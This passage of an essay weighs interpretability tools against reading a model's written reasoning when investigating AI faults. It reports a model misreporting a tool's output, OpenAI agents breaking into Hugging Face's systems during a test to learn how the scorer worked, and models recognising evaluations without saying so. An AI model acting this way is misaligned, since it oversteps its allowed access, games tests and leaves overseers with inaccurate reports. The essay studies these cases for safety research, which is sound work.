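Anthropic also used sparse-autoencoder features to search its training records. Features related to being tested were active in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning records. Some of these came from tasks that appeared to be broken, such as one that asked the model to use an empty database. Searching by feature is a sensible way to choose which records to read when there are a huge number of them. But the model usually also wrote that it might be in a test, so searching its written reasoning might have found many of the same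 tasks.

In another case, the interpretability tools at first suggested the wrong diagnosis. Anthropic gave the model a software tool that returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which made the researchers suspect a deliberate lie. They then traced how the model had produced 491. It had calculated the number while reading the question, before it used the tool, and this earlier result had outweighed the tool's output.

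The deception features became active after the model had written 491, so they may reflect the false report without causing it. A developer who relied on the features alone might have tried to train the model to be more honest, when making it attend more closely to tool results might have been more useful. Even the better diagnosis covers only what happened inside the model, not what in training made it favour its own calculation.

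### Russian answers to English questions

The strongest published case for white-box tools in this group concerns early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they sat drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The activation oracle had linked the text to Russian at the word "next", before the prompt mentioned vodka. At "sitting", it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. Anthropic found similar signs in four other conversations, each with a different language.

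The system card explains what the model had inferred about the user, but does not give a cause in the training data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that a method for making Claude describe its own internal numerical values helped researchers find the training data responsible. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions led the researchers to suspect that the data contained English prompts paired with answers in other languages. They then confirmed that such data existed.

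A description of the model's internal values suggested a cause that researchers could check in the data, which is close to what supporters of interpretability hope for. The researchers may not have needed the description, though. Someone who sees a model answer English questions in Russian might look for English questions with Russian answers in the training data, and a program that identifies languages could find such pairs almost as easily as OpenAI found the goblins. In the four published cases that Karvonen and colleagues checked, the behaviour alone was enough to suggest each cause.

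The description may still have saved time by suggesting that the model was reacting to signs of translation, which would make some kinds of faulty data more likely than others. Nobody has reported how long the search took, or how long it would have taken without the tool.

### Using recorded reasoning after an incident

Written reasoning exposed the conflict in the triangle problem, and it can also help investigators understand what an agent was trying to do. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning and concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

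Such records can leave out important information. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the institute's findings in the model's system card. In 2.3 percent of interactions, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet when asked which of two conversations was a test, the newer model was right 80 percent of the time and the older one 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A developer who counted only mentions of testing would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

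Anthropic tried to measure this unspoken recognition with the activation oracle. It took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses in a contrived blackmail scenario. If the oracle's description of even one token suggested that the model recognised a test, the whole response counted. By this measure, recognition was very common. But the method can greatly exaggerate small errors. If the oracle wrongly suggested a test for 5 percent of tokens, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm per response would be

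$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The true error rate may be much lower than 5 percent, and errors on neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent. Still, a high rate on this measure is weak evidence unless it is compared with the rate on text where the oracle should find nothing.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. Developers who find faults by reading the reasoning would then need other ways to find them.

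### Choices about what to publish

Companies decide which investigations the public hears about. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did about the three serving faults. Companies can also publish a story about goblins more easily than one about a fault that harmed users and nobody could explain. Those that develop interpretability tools have a further reason to describe cases where the tools worked. The companies' accounts are therefore at least as selective as researchers' case reports.

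Like those reports, they lack a comparison with another method. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality about four months after its first count of goblins. A white-box tool might have alerted the investigators sooner or distracted them.

Companies could test whether white-box tools speed up debugging by using incidents they have already solved. They could give the same records to many AI agents, let only half of them use white-box tools, and measure how long each half took to find the known cause. Unlike the engineers who solved the original case, the agents wouldn't know the answer, provided that the company had never published the incident. The agents would also need access to the training data and the serving records, because OpenAI found its faulty reward and Anthropic its compiler bug outside the model itself.
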